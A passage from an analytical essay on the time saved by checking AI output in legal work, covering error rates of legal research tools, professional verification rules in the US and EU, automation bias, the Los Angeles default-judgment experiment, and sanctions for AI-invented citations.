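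CABINET could work the same way, by showing its highlights only after the expert has made her selection. Lawyer B could then notice the limiting sentence, if the software highlighted it. But she would first have to read the opinion without help, so she would probably save much less time than the law students did with highlighting.

It may be worth having judges read through legal material themselves even if software could select the right passages perfectly. Koenecke and colleagues argue that sifting the material and deciding what is relevant may be part of how a judge deliberates. A judge who skips this work may decide more hastily, even with all the right passages in front of her.

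## What checking costs and how much of it the rules require

Reading an opinion takes far longer than labelling its sentences, so a user who still reads it herself can save time only on the labelling. Checking a label plausibly takes less work than assigning one. It is much less obvious that checking takes less work than doing the research when law firms use the AI products they now buy for legal research, which answer questions in prose and cite cases.

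### Checking a label and checking a research answer

The condition for saving time on a label, c + e × r < m, also applies to other outputs. Here c is the time it takes to check an output, e is the share of outputs that need correcting, r is the time each correction takes, and m is the time it takes to do the work by hand. The times below are assumptions.

Suppose a CABINET user needs 20 seconds to label a sentence unaided, 8 seconds to check a proposed label and 15 seconds to correct a wrong one. If she corrects a quarter of the labels, she spends an average of 8 + 0.25 × 15 = 11.75 seconds per sentence. She saves 41% of the labelling time, though that is just under two minutes for a brief of 14 sentences.

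With these times, even a much worse tool would save her time, and she would break even only if she had to correct 80% of the labels. But a good tool may not help if checks are slow. If she has to reread the paragraph before she can judge a label, and each check takes 17 seconds, she loses time with the same classifier (17 + 3.75 = 20.75 seconds).

Suppose a lawyer asks a research tool whether a landlord can enforce an unsigned lease. Researching the question by hand would take her 60 minutes. The tool answers almost at once and cites six cases. If she can be sure of the answer only by redoing the research, the check takes 60 minutes and she saves no time. Even if the tool were perfect, she wouldn't know that, so she would still have to do the full check.

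She could instead read only the six cited cases, at five minutes each. If a quarter of the answers turn out wrong and she redoes the research for those by hand, she spends an average of 30 + 0.25 × 60 = 45 minutes per answer.

| Task | c | e | r | Total with the tool | m | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a sentence | 8 s | 0.25 | 15 s | 11.75 s | 20 s | 41% |
| Research answer, reading only the cited cases | 30 min | 0.25 | 60 min | 45 min | 60 min | 25% |
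| Research answer, redoing the research | 60 min | 0.25 | 5 min | 61.25 min | 60 min | −2% |

(In the last row a correction takes only five minutes, because by then she has already found the right answer.)

The lighter check, reading only the six cases the tool cited, saves the lawyer a quarter of an hour but catches only errors in what the tool included. If the tool left out a seventh case that goes the other way, she may not learn of it from the other six. She therefore saves some of that time by accepting the risk of missing such a case.

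Even the lighter check requires more than confirming that the six cases exist. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper on how to test legal AI, lists what decides whether a source supports a legal claim: the jurisdiction, the date, the forum, the stage of the proceedings, and the source's status and content. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study with American public defenders, one participant gave the example of asking the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer sounds reasonable and cites a real case, but the lawyer has to read the case to find that the tool has misstated it.

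Another participant asked ChatGPT to find a provision in Washington State's code. Its first answer was wrong, but with some "babysitting" the defender got the right one fairly quickly. Checking this kind of answer takes little effort, since anyone can open the code and see whether the section deals with the subject.

### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible, because any gain in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand. He reasons that generative AI has no grasp of whether its output is true and doesn't reveal how it arrived at it. Lawyers owe duties of honesty and integrity and must not mislead the court, so they have to verify whatever the AI produces.

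In a later commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. Yuvaraj's reason is that as lawyers trust AI more, its mistakes harm their clients more and checking becomes more important.

*The paradox of the value of verification* (Ramirez, 2025) expresses the net value of using AI as the efficiency gained minus the cost of verification. This formula is hard to disagree with because it is close to a definition. The claim that the cost of verification grows until it cancels the gain does need an argument.

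The label example suggests that checking need not cancel out the time saved. A user who labels 100 sentences with the tool instead of ten has ten times as much checking to do, but her net saving also rises tenfold, from about 80 seconds to nearly 14 minutes. The paradox holds only if checking an item takes about as long as doing it. This is true of the research answer if the lawyer has to redo the research, but not of the label.

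Ramirez adds that checking takes longer as the task becomes more complex. That seems right, but a complex contract also takes longer to draft by hand, so complexity alone doesn't determine whether the tool saves time.

High stakes oblige a lawyer to check, but the task determines how much work the check takes. Leigh Vickery of the legal services company Level Legal, writing in Law Journal Newsletters (2026), says that verification is light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. That conflates how much a mistake matters with how hard it is to find. A quotation in a brief to a supreme court matters a great deal, but a lawyer can check it in a minute by opening the source. Checking whether a rough overview of an unfamiliar field is complete requires learning the field, even though the overview may matter very little.

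Yuvaraj's evidence doesn't settle the question either. The paper draws on cases in which courts reprimanded lawyers for inaccurate AI-generated material. These cases show that some lawyers skipped the check or did it badly, but they are little help in estimating how long a proper check would have taken. Yuvaraj offers no new measurements of that time.

### The practitioners' reply

In *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article on the Canadian legal website Slaw, a practitioner objects that lawyers don't have to use AI for everything or nothing. They adopt it for the parts of a file where it helps, and a tool that is no good for research may still be good for a first draft. The time model supports this objection, because whether AI saves time depends on how c compares with m for each task.

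A lawyer working alone can save only search time by using the tool. Her 60 minutes of research by hand already include reading the cases, and she still has to read them when the tool finds them. For her, this weakens the critic's second objection, which is that lawyers check everything anyway, including junior colleagues' memos and expert reports.

Checking time matters more for a partner who would otherwise have given the question to a junior lawyer. If she spends 30 minutes checking the junior's memo and would spend 40 checking the tool's answer, using the tool takes ten more minutes of her time and saves all of the junior's. But she may check the junior's memo quickly because she has read twenty others by the same person and knows where that person tends to go wrong, and she may not know this about the tool.

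The critic also says that editing a draft of, say, 60% quality is faster than starting from a blank page, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found other ways. The article gives no times for either comparison, so the disagreement is between one practitioner's experience and one academic's hypothesis.

A lawyer with more than three decades in practice commented under the article that no data were needed. A lawyer may search for quite a while before she can be sure that a case doesn't exist, a problem that textbooks and ordinary case indexes don't cause. The same lawyer added that the burden of checking applies as much to what the AI leaves out as to what it includes. This second point seems stronger, because a good legal database usually makes it easy to spot an invented case, but no database shows what is missing from an answer.

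### How often research tools are wrong

The critic also objects that Yuvaraj relies on dated studies and on general chatbots, which no lawyer should use for research. Specialised research tools mostly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a legal database and a language model then writes an answer from the results. The model should invent less because it has real documents to work from.

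In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial legal AI tools. The tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions, although vendors had marketed some as free of hallucinations. In an earlier study, general-purpose models had failed on at least 58% of the questions.

With the times assumed in the lease example, a lawyer who reads the six cited cases and redoes the research when the answer is wrong would spend about 40 minutes per question at the lower error rate and 50 at the higher one. Both are less than the 60 minutes she would spend without the tool. But halving the error rate saves her only ten minutes, because she can't tell in advance which answers are right and still has to spend 30 minutes checking each one.

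These rates describe products as they were in 2024, and comparable newer figures are hard to find. Williams (July 2026) and *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cite them. The newer evidence mostly concerns general chatbots. When Liu and colleagues compared eight generations of ChatGPT models, the rate of invented or faulty citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, which is no longer a current model, produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This year's model may need less checking than last year's, but a lawyer has no firm basis for assuming so.

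Vendors' claims about time don't help much, because they describe how long it takes to produce a survey of state law, not to check it. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), vendors advertise that Lexis+ AI can survey the law of all fifty states in minutes instead of weeks, and that Westlaw can save "hours or even days" on the same job. If a lawyer then reads one statute per state, at five minutes each, the check takes a little over four hours. She would still save a lot of time, so the paradox looks too pessimistic here. But where the tool reports no statute, she has nothing to open and has to search that state's code herself to confirm the result.

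Software can take over some of the checking. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems that look for faulty citations in legal briefs, and the best reached an F1 of 0.69. The system with the highest recall found 83% of the errors but raised more false alarms than correct ones, as Williams notes. The systems reliably spotted nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but were much weaker on wrong page references and on real cases that the brief misrepresents. So far, the software is best at checks that a person could already do quickly, and lawyers still have to read the cited cases.

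### What American rules ask of lawyers

Professional rules set a minimum for checking, so a lawyer can't choose a method on cost alone. In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion isn't binding on lawyers, as Business Law Today notes, but New York's bar committees and courts draw on it. Under the opinion, the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

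The committee's example is a lawyer who needs summaries of a large number of contracts. If she checks some of the tool's summaries and finds them accurate, she may rely on the rest. Sampling takes much less time than checking every summary, but she may need a larger sample than she expects. If she checks 20 summaries at random and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). She would have to check about 300 and find no mistakes to lower that limit to 1%.

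Test results can also go out of date. A National Law Review critique of the ABA opinion points out that vendors keep updating the models and changing the safeguards, so a lawyer's experience with a tool last week may not predict how it performs today. The ABA committee called these tools "a rapidly moving target". The danger is greatest when a lawyer who has come to trust a tool for one task, such as summaries, carries that confidence to another, such as case-law research.

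The contract example is also a poor guide to legal research. In *Generative AI and the Duty of Competence Conundrum*, Choi and Kalogjera-Sackellares (2025) distinguish two duties a lawyer might have when doing research. A duty to verify would require her to confirm that the cited cases are real and support the claims. A duty of expertise would require her to know the area of law, including the cases against her, well enough to judge the answer as an expert would.

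They argue that the rules imply a duty of expertise. A lawyer who lacks the necessary knowledge may acquire it or consult a competent lawyer. New York's bar association treats AI as a nonlawyer, so consulting the tool doesn't count, and she has to acquire the knowledge herself. They also note that checking citations can't reveal an adverse case that the tool left out. They acknowledge that neither the ABA nor the New York bar association states such a duty clearly.

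If they are right, how long a check takes depends heavily on who does it. A landlord-and-tenant specialist could check the lease answer by reading the six cases. A tax lawyer would first have to learn the law of leases, which could easily take longer than the 60 minutes of research. The tax lawyer also has more reason to ask the tool.

New York's courts have taken a different approach from the ABA. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules, effective 1 June 2026. It permits lawyers and parties to use AI in preparing court papers and advises against requiring them to disclose it. It also contains a model rule that each court may choose to adopt. Under that rule, anyone who files a paper prepared with AI must "carefully review" it and independently ensure that it contains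 no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

The model rule is optional, and the order places the duty of careful review only in that rule. A notice from the New York State Unified Court System, dated the day after Part 161 took effect, nevertheless describes careful review as a requirement of Part 161 itself. Lawyers must still check their papers where the model rule doesn't apply, because older rules already make a signature on any court paper a certification that it contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous argument.

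Unlike the ABA's opinion, the model rule requires the same careful review whether a lawyer used AI to polish a paragraph or to write the whole brief. The only result she must guarantee is that the paper contains nothing invented, and inventions are the easiest errors for her to find. A real case that doesn't support the argument is not "fabricated or fictitious", though she might still breach her other duties by citing it.

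California may go further. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Depending on what "accurate" means, lawyers might have to read every case they cite.

### Court tools under the EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates the tool as well as the person using it. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The article does not specify how much the overseer must check.

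Only some legal tools are high-risk. Point 8(a) of the Act's Annex III covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A European version of the Los Angeles default-judgment tool would probably qualify. A law firm's research assistant would not qualify under this point, even if it ran on the same software as a judge's, because the Act classifies systems by the provider's intended purpose. The Annex also lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes in education, so a law school's version of CABINET might be high-risk even if a law firm's version was not.

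Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers can't avoid these duties by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class. It can count only as evidence for a separate exemption, such as the one for narrow procedural or preparatory work.

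In arguing for CABINET, Westermann and colleagues treat the expert's check as a reason to accept a less accurate classifier. The Act's approach is close to the reverse, since the provider of a high-risk system must make human oversight possible and also meet requirements on the system's own accuracy.

The guidelines aren't binding, as the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains, and won't be even after the Commission adopts a final version. The duties themselves don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems listed in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

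The new start date for the high-risk rules is 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market by then generally comes under them only if its provider later makes significant changes to its design. A stricter rule applies to systems intended for public authorities, which matters for courts.

### Checking in proportion to unknown error rates

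Under the ABA's sliding scale, lawyers check a tool in proportion to its risk. This seems sensible, since a spelling correction doesn't warrant an hour of checking. But lawyers have to know how risky a tool is to apply the scale, and Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues that they have no way of knowing.

In Williams's analysis, the rules require what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To decide how much to check, a lawyer would need to know how often the tool fails at the task at hand, how serious the failures are, and how likely she is to notice them. Published studies cover at most how often a tool fails, and only for particular products at one point in time. Magesh and colleagues had already observed in 2024 that lawyers need specific information about risks to meet their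 duties, and that no legal AI company had supplied it.

Williams found that the rules, policies, reports and training materials on AI in New York's courts repeatedly call for missing evidence about the tools' accuracy. One training course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and, if so, whether it is "considered acceptable". The state bar has conceded that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available.

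Institutions have responded to the lack of data with procedures. Law firms write policies that tell lawyers to verify AI output but not how thoroughly. The courts approve tools for judges and staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it is good at any particular task. Bar associations recommend that lawyers get training and consult specialists, who have no better data than anyone else. Legal aid organisations are supposed to track their own error rates, and at least one judge has improvised reliability tests while deciding a case. Williams complains that this leaves the measuring to the people least equipped to do it, and that each of them starts from nothing because nobody shares the results.

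Williams explains persuasively why "careful review" can mean almost anything, but goes too far in arguing that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents because each one is unique. An error rate can't prove that a particular memo is sound, but researchers can still measure how often a tool goes wrong over a set of test questions, as Magesh and colleagues did. Williams's own proposals include reporting failure rates by task.

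It is less clear how much checking such error rates would save. If a vendor could prove that only 1% of its tool's citations are invented, a brief with 20 citations would still have an 18% chance of containing at least one invented case, assuming the errors are independent, and one may be enough for a sanction. Even at 0.1%, the chance would still be 2%. Error rates would therefore be most useful for work that can tolerate a few mistakes, such as a first survey of the case law. For a court filing, a lawyer could use them to decide where to look hardest, but she would still have to look up every citation.

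Until better evidence exists, Williams sees five options for a lawyer who finds a tool's output costly to check.

| Option | Time compared with working by hand | Errors the tool may leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the task | None spent | None, but the client has to find help elsewhere |
| Do the task without the tool | The same | None |
| Split the task and use the tool only where its reliability is known and its output can be checked | Less, if those parts are large enough | Few, if the checks work |
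| Use the tool and verify everything | About the same, or more | Few |
| Use the tool, verify what she can and accept the remaining risk | Less | Whatever she couldn't check |

Checking all of the AI's output can mean redoing the work, which is the paradox Yuvaraj describes. Checking only part of it is probably the most tempting option, because it saves time and the result looks the same to others. But the lawyer's signature covers the whole filing, including the parts she didn't check.

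Splitting the task is the most promising of the five. In CABINET, for example, the expert chooses the sentences and the classifier only proposes headings for them. For this to work, the expert needs to know how reliable the tool is at its part of the job, and she must be able to check its proposals with little effort and notice the wrong headings.

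## How often reviewers catch the tool's errors

Westermann and colleagues' argument works only if the expert catches enough of the tool's errors that her finished brief is about as accurate as one she would have written by hand. Whether it is depends on the errors she misses, the correct labels she wrongly changes, and the mistakes she would have made without the tool.

### What remains after review

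As before, e is the share of outputs that the tool gets wrong. From here on, c is the detection rate and no longer the checking time, and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. Then:

residual error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the tool's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors she adds. Suppose a tool mislabels 25% of the sentences, and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors but changes 2% of the correct labels to wrong ones. Then 5% + 1.5% = 6.5% of the labels in the finished brief are wrong.

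That is lower than the tool's 25%, but it should be compared with the error rate of the same expert working unaided. If she would have mislabelled 10% of the sentences by hand, the tool has made her more accurate, but if she would have mislabelled 4%, it has made her brief less accurate, even if it saved her time. The labelling studies discussed earlier can't show which is true, because they treat the expert's labels as correct.

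The second term matters more as tools improve. If a tool mislabels only 2% of the sentences and the same reviewer checks its work, she leaves 2.4% of the labels wrong. She corrects most of the tool's errors but adds more than she corrects, so her review makes the brief slightly worse.

A single detection rate can also be misleading, because some errors are much easier to notice than others. Suppose a hypothetical classifier gets 25 of 100 labels wrong. Fifteen are obvious slips, such as a question labelled as a fact, and ten confuse the holding with the reasoning, which is harder to notice.

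| Kind of error | Wrong labels | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious slips | 15 | 95% | 0.75 |
| Holding confused with reasoning | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| **Total** | **25** | **77%** | **5.75** |

About six errors remain in the finished brief, and five of them concern the holding, which is what the reader most needs. A better classifier might not improve the brief much. If a new version made none of the 15 slips, its error rate would drop from 25% to 10%, but the brief would still contain five errors. This worry is realistic because GPT-5.4 was also weakest on conclusions.

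The best quantitative evidence comes from Worledge and colleagues' experiment on default judgments in Los Angeles, which compared people working with and without the tool.

### The default-judgment experiment

Staff at the Los Angeles court review up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt-collection cases each year. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt-collection cases filed there, so there is rarely an opponent to point out a defect. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and must verify more than a dozen requirements.

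Worledge and colleagues first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. Three trained law students checked each case, and the majority view on each requirement counted as correct. In 4% of the cases, they found a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt that was too old to sue over. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% the plaintiff should have corrected the papers first.

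The students took 14 minutes per case on average, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys. The audit sampled 92 cases from requests for judgment and found six that the court should have rejected but had not. Unaided review under real working conditions is therefore a low standard for a tool to beat.

The tool breaks each requirement into smaller questions and supports each recommendation with a short explanation and quotations or tables. For example, it recommends "Satisfied" on whether the plaintiff stated the date of the last payment, and quotes the sentence in the complaint that gives the date as 4 December 2022. The user can open that page of the filing before she decides.

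The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them an 80-minute training course designed with a court attorney who specialises in these reviews. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool, in separate rooms. Both groups had the same checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and each group produced 204 case reviews.

Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. The 6.0% in the study's abstract is the same accuracy gain, expressed as a percentage of the unaided students' accuracy.

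| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Student alone | Tool alone | Student with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of later sales of the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% |
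| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request asks for no more than the complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the payment date, the balance and the address. For each of these, the user has to search many pages to find the fact but can check it quickly once she has it.

Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were wrong 11.6% of the time, the tool alone 7.3%, and students with the tool 6.3%. Students with the tool were wrong much less often than students alone, which is the comparison that matters for the court. But their error rate was only one percentage point below the tool's own, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

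Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the tool's mistakes, yet the students' error rate was 6.3%, only one percentage point below the tool's 7.3%. If they caught 60% of the mistakes, that alone would have lowered the error rate to 2.9%. By the formula, they must then also have overruled between 3% and 4% of the tool's correct recommendations to end up at 6.3%.

Students with the tool did worse than the tool alone on only one requirement, shown in the last row of the table. Based on the published precision and recall, students without the tool caught about 11 of the 18 defects, and those with it caught about 17. But the students with the tool also rejected about 18 valid requests, compared with about 13 for the others, so nearly all their errors were false alarms. A court more worried about inflated claims than about delaying valid ones might consider this the tool's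 best result.

Elsewhere the tool mostly reduced false alarms. Across all seven requirements, students rejected roughly 75 valid items with the tool and 145 without it. They missed 14 of the 89 defects with the tool and 22 without it, and six of the eight additional defects caught were in the last row. On the record of later sales, each group caught three of the six defects.

The court approves almost everything, while the unaided students were quick to reject. Worledge and colleagues point out that the students' quick rejections left less room for the tool to improve their detection of defects. The tool might therefore help more at the court, though the experiment can't confirm that.

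### How the study measured over-reliance

A user who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, so accepting it doesn't prove she relied on it. Worledge and colleagues therefore compared the group that had the tool with the group that didn't on the same cases. They counted over-reliance when a student with the tool accepted a wrong recommendation about a requirement that was reviewed correctly without the tool. They counted appropriate reliance when a student with the tool accepted a correct recommendation about a requirement that was reviewed incorrectly without the tool.

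Over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement, but it turned up across the requirements. The gains from appropriate reliance outweighed it.

The measure is sensible but rough. It compares different students, so some of the apparent over-reliance may reflect differences in how careful they were. The tool also made only about 100 mistakes in 1,428 recommendations, including about four on the sworn declaration, too few to estimate a detection rate for each kind of error.

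The setting was also easier than the court's in some ways. The students had ten minutes per case instead of four, and an explicit checklist, which may improve accuracy by itself. But they were new to the task, whereas court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. The study lasted four hours, so it couldn't show whether people check less carefully after months with a tool that is usually right. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

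### Why capable reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can affect even a reviewer who has all the knowledge she needs. If CABINET proposes the label "holding" for a sentence, she only has to decide whether that label seems wrong, rather than classify the sentence herself. She may then accept "holding" for a borderline sentence that she would have called "reasoning" on her own. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, an article on why people fail to monitor automated systems properly, notes that researchers have observed the problem in experts as well as novices.

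The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the tool. Suppose an expert would mislabel 10% of the sentences by hand and the tool mislabels 25%. Assume she catches a wrong label whenever she would have labelled that sentence correctly herself. If her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, both are wrong on 2.5% of the sentences, and she catches 90% of the tool's errors. If the tool mislabels every sentence she would, both are wrong on 10%, so she catches only 60% of its errors and is no more accurate than she would be by hand.

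There is little evidence on how much reviewers' mistakes overlap with the tool's in legal work. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students and the tool may have made different errors and corrected each other's, but did not test this. The mistakes probably overlap a good deal for the labels in a case brief, since trained people and classifiers both have trouble telling rules from analysis.

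Time pressure probably lowers the detection rate too, though there is little direct evidence. One participant in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* expected people short of time to accept AI output without checking it, and wanted regulation to require a human check. Lawyers' workloads make this plausible. Some public defenders in Louisiana have had as many as 1,000 clients, and the four minutes in Los Angeles is much less than the 14 that the auditors needed. Less time would also hurt unaided reviewers, so the tool's advantage could grow or shrink.

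### When errors are rare

The best evidence on missed errors comes from outside law. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects, and researchers vary how often a target is present. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when a target appears in 10% of trials or fewer. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport security staff.

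Wandering attention seems to be a large part of why people miss rare errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

People who monitor machines have a similar problem. In an earlier experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, but even then they caught fewer than people who did the task manually. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, reports that people get worse at spotting infrequent signals the longer they keep watch.

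A more accurate tool could therefore lead to a less accurate result. Suppose a new version cuts the tool's error rate from 25% to 10%, but the reviewer relaxes and her detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. Leaving aside any errors she adds, the error rate after review rises from 5% to 6%. If her detection rate fell only to 60%, the error rate after review would be 4%, which is still an improvement.

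The visual search figures don't apply directly to legal review, because a searcher has to find a target that may not be there, while a CABINET user judges one proposed label at a time. In the Los Angeles experiment, the tool was wrong about 7% of the time. Searchers miss many targets that are this rare, but the students caught most of the tool's mistakes. However, the students had just finished their training and had to enter a decision on every question, so a clerk who has used the tool for a few months may be less alert than they were.

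Rare errors are also hard to guard against. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. The only one that worked was adding bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

A legal tool could copy this by planting known errors and telling the reviewer which ones she missed. In the formula, this would probably raise both c and f. That may help overall if the tool is often wrong, but it could do more harm than good if the tool is nearly always right. The software would also have to remove every planted error afterwards.

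### Why quotations help more than explanations

Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations of a model's recommendations made people more likely to accept wrong ones. Some explanations were free text, and others marked the parts of the input that had influenced the model. A language model's stated reasons may also differ from what actually produced its answer.

According to the cited research, explanations work better when they let the user check the recommendation against evidence. Suppose the tool says that a lawsuit is on time because the plaintiff filed it within four years of the last payment. This sounds reasonable whether or not it is true. If the tool also quotes the payment date, the reviewer can compare it with the filing date and see that the plaintiff filed five years after the payment.

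Even a genuine quotation can support a wrong recommendation. For example, the complaint may give one payment date while a bank statement forty pages later gives an earlier one, and the tool may quote only the complaint.

The Los Angeles experiment doesn't show how much the quotations contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The students' results are consistent with the earlier research, but a plain "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" might have produced some of the gain.

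### Easy checks that lawyers skip

A reviewer can catch an error only if she looks for it. Lawyers have a duty to verify what they file, and looking up whether a case exists usually takes a few minutes at most. Invented citations in court filings show that lawyers sometimes skip even this check.

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge Castel (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty on two New York lawyers and their firm. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for research, and it invented cases that were then cited in a filing. The other, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but didn't look at any of the cited cases. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

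Schwartz did look up one of the cases, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. He assumed that it was unpublished or hard to access, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". Castel notes that it is unclear whether he searched before the first filing or before a later one, but either way Schwartz didn't disclose the result. The failed search was evidence that the case was fake, and he explained it away because he trusted the tool, which is an extreme form of automation bias.

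On 8 June 2026, in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned four lawyers, two on each side. Their filings cited six cases that didn't exist. By then, it was less plausible than in 2023 for a lawyer to say he didn't know chatbots invented cases.

The city's lead lawyer was a partner in the firm mentioned earlier, whose policy required independent verification. Most of the training courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI, and the court found that she also knew the tool wasn't designed for Mississippi law. The lead lawyer on the other side had used AI to draft a brief and hadn't checked it either. She apologised to the court, but two months later she filed more invented authorities in a bankruptcy case.

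Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature appeared on the filings, and neither had checked the citations. Adding a second reviewer doesn't raise the detection rate if she assumes the first one checked the citations.

The city's lead lawyer pointed out that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases she cited were fake. The court gave her no credit for this and quoted an Alabama decision warning that leniency would encourage lawyers who are already confident in their conclusions to use AI without checking. Expertise may not make review safer, because an expert who already agrees with a sentence has less reason to open the case cited for it.

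Reminders to check the tool's output don't always help. In the Law Gazette in 2026, the journalist Joanna Goodman describes an English case in which a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons submitted inaccurate AI-generated material. The chat record showed that the tool had repeatedly reminded the user to check citations against authoritative sources. When the judge questioned a citation, the lawyer replied with another inaccurate explanation from the AI.

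Courts have also missed AI errors. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge. The judge had issued an order with an invented citation and statements attributed to people who didn't exist, after a law clerk used AI to help prepare it.

### Why the number of cases gives no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill, up from 1,598 reported by Goodman for 9 June. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

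These numbers show that the problem is common enough to matter, but we can't use them to calculate how often lawyers miss an invented case. The database doesn't count the filings that lawyers prepared with AI. If there were 10,000 of them, 800 cases would be 8%, and if there were a million, 0.08%. The database also leaves out every invented case that a lawyer caught before filing, and we would need those to calculate a detection rate.

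The count of failures is incomplete too. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so unnoticed inventions don't appear. The increase since June could mean that more people are using AI, that they are checking less, or that judges and opponents are getting better at spotting fakes.

### Real cases that don't support the claim

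The database mostly records invented cases. The public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* said that misleading summaries and misread cases are harder to detect. One asked a tool about the standard for declaring a mistrial because of something that happened after the trial. It returned a real case that had included a mistrial, but the decision was about a later trial, and the mistrial wasn't at issue. A citation lookup would not have caught this error, because the case exists.

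Hicks lists two further mistakes that a lawyer can miss even if she reads the cited case. One is relying on a case that a later court has overturned. To find that out, she needs a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. The other is conceding a point that the brief didn't need to concede, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

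Detection rates probably fall as the checks require more time or knowledge, but according to Williams, existing studies of legal AI don't measure this.

In litigation, an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes, but contracts often lack this protection. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told Goodman that errors in commercial agreements may stay hidden until something goes wrong and the parties have to rely on the text. A clause can be well written and legally valid but wrong for the deal, and by the time anyone notices, the lawyer who approved it may have moved to another firm.

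## Document review in litigation: checking a sample

In the Los Angeles experiment a person decided every question, but a large lawsuit involves far too many documents for people to review each one. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Andrew Peck, 2012), a ruling by a federal magistrate judge in New York, dealt with an employer that had about three million emails to search. At a minute each, one lawyer would take about 25 years to read them all.

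The most important errors here are omissions, meaning responsive documents that the other side never receives and may not know about. Lawyers estimate the number of omissions by reading a random sample.

### How the software ranks the documents

In a dispute between two mining companies, both sides told the court how their software would work, and Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, attached their account to the ruling. The process goes roughly like this:

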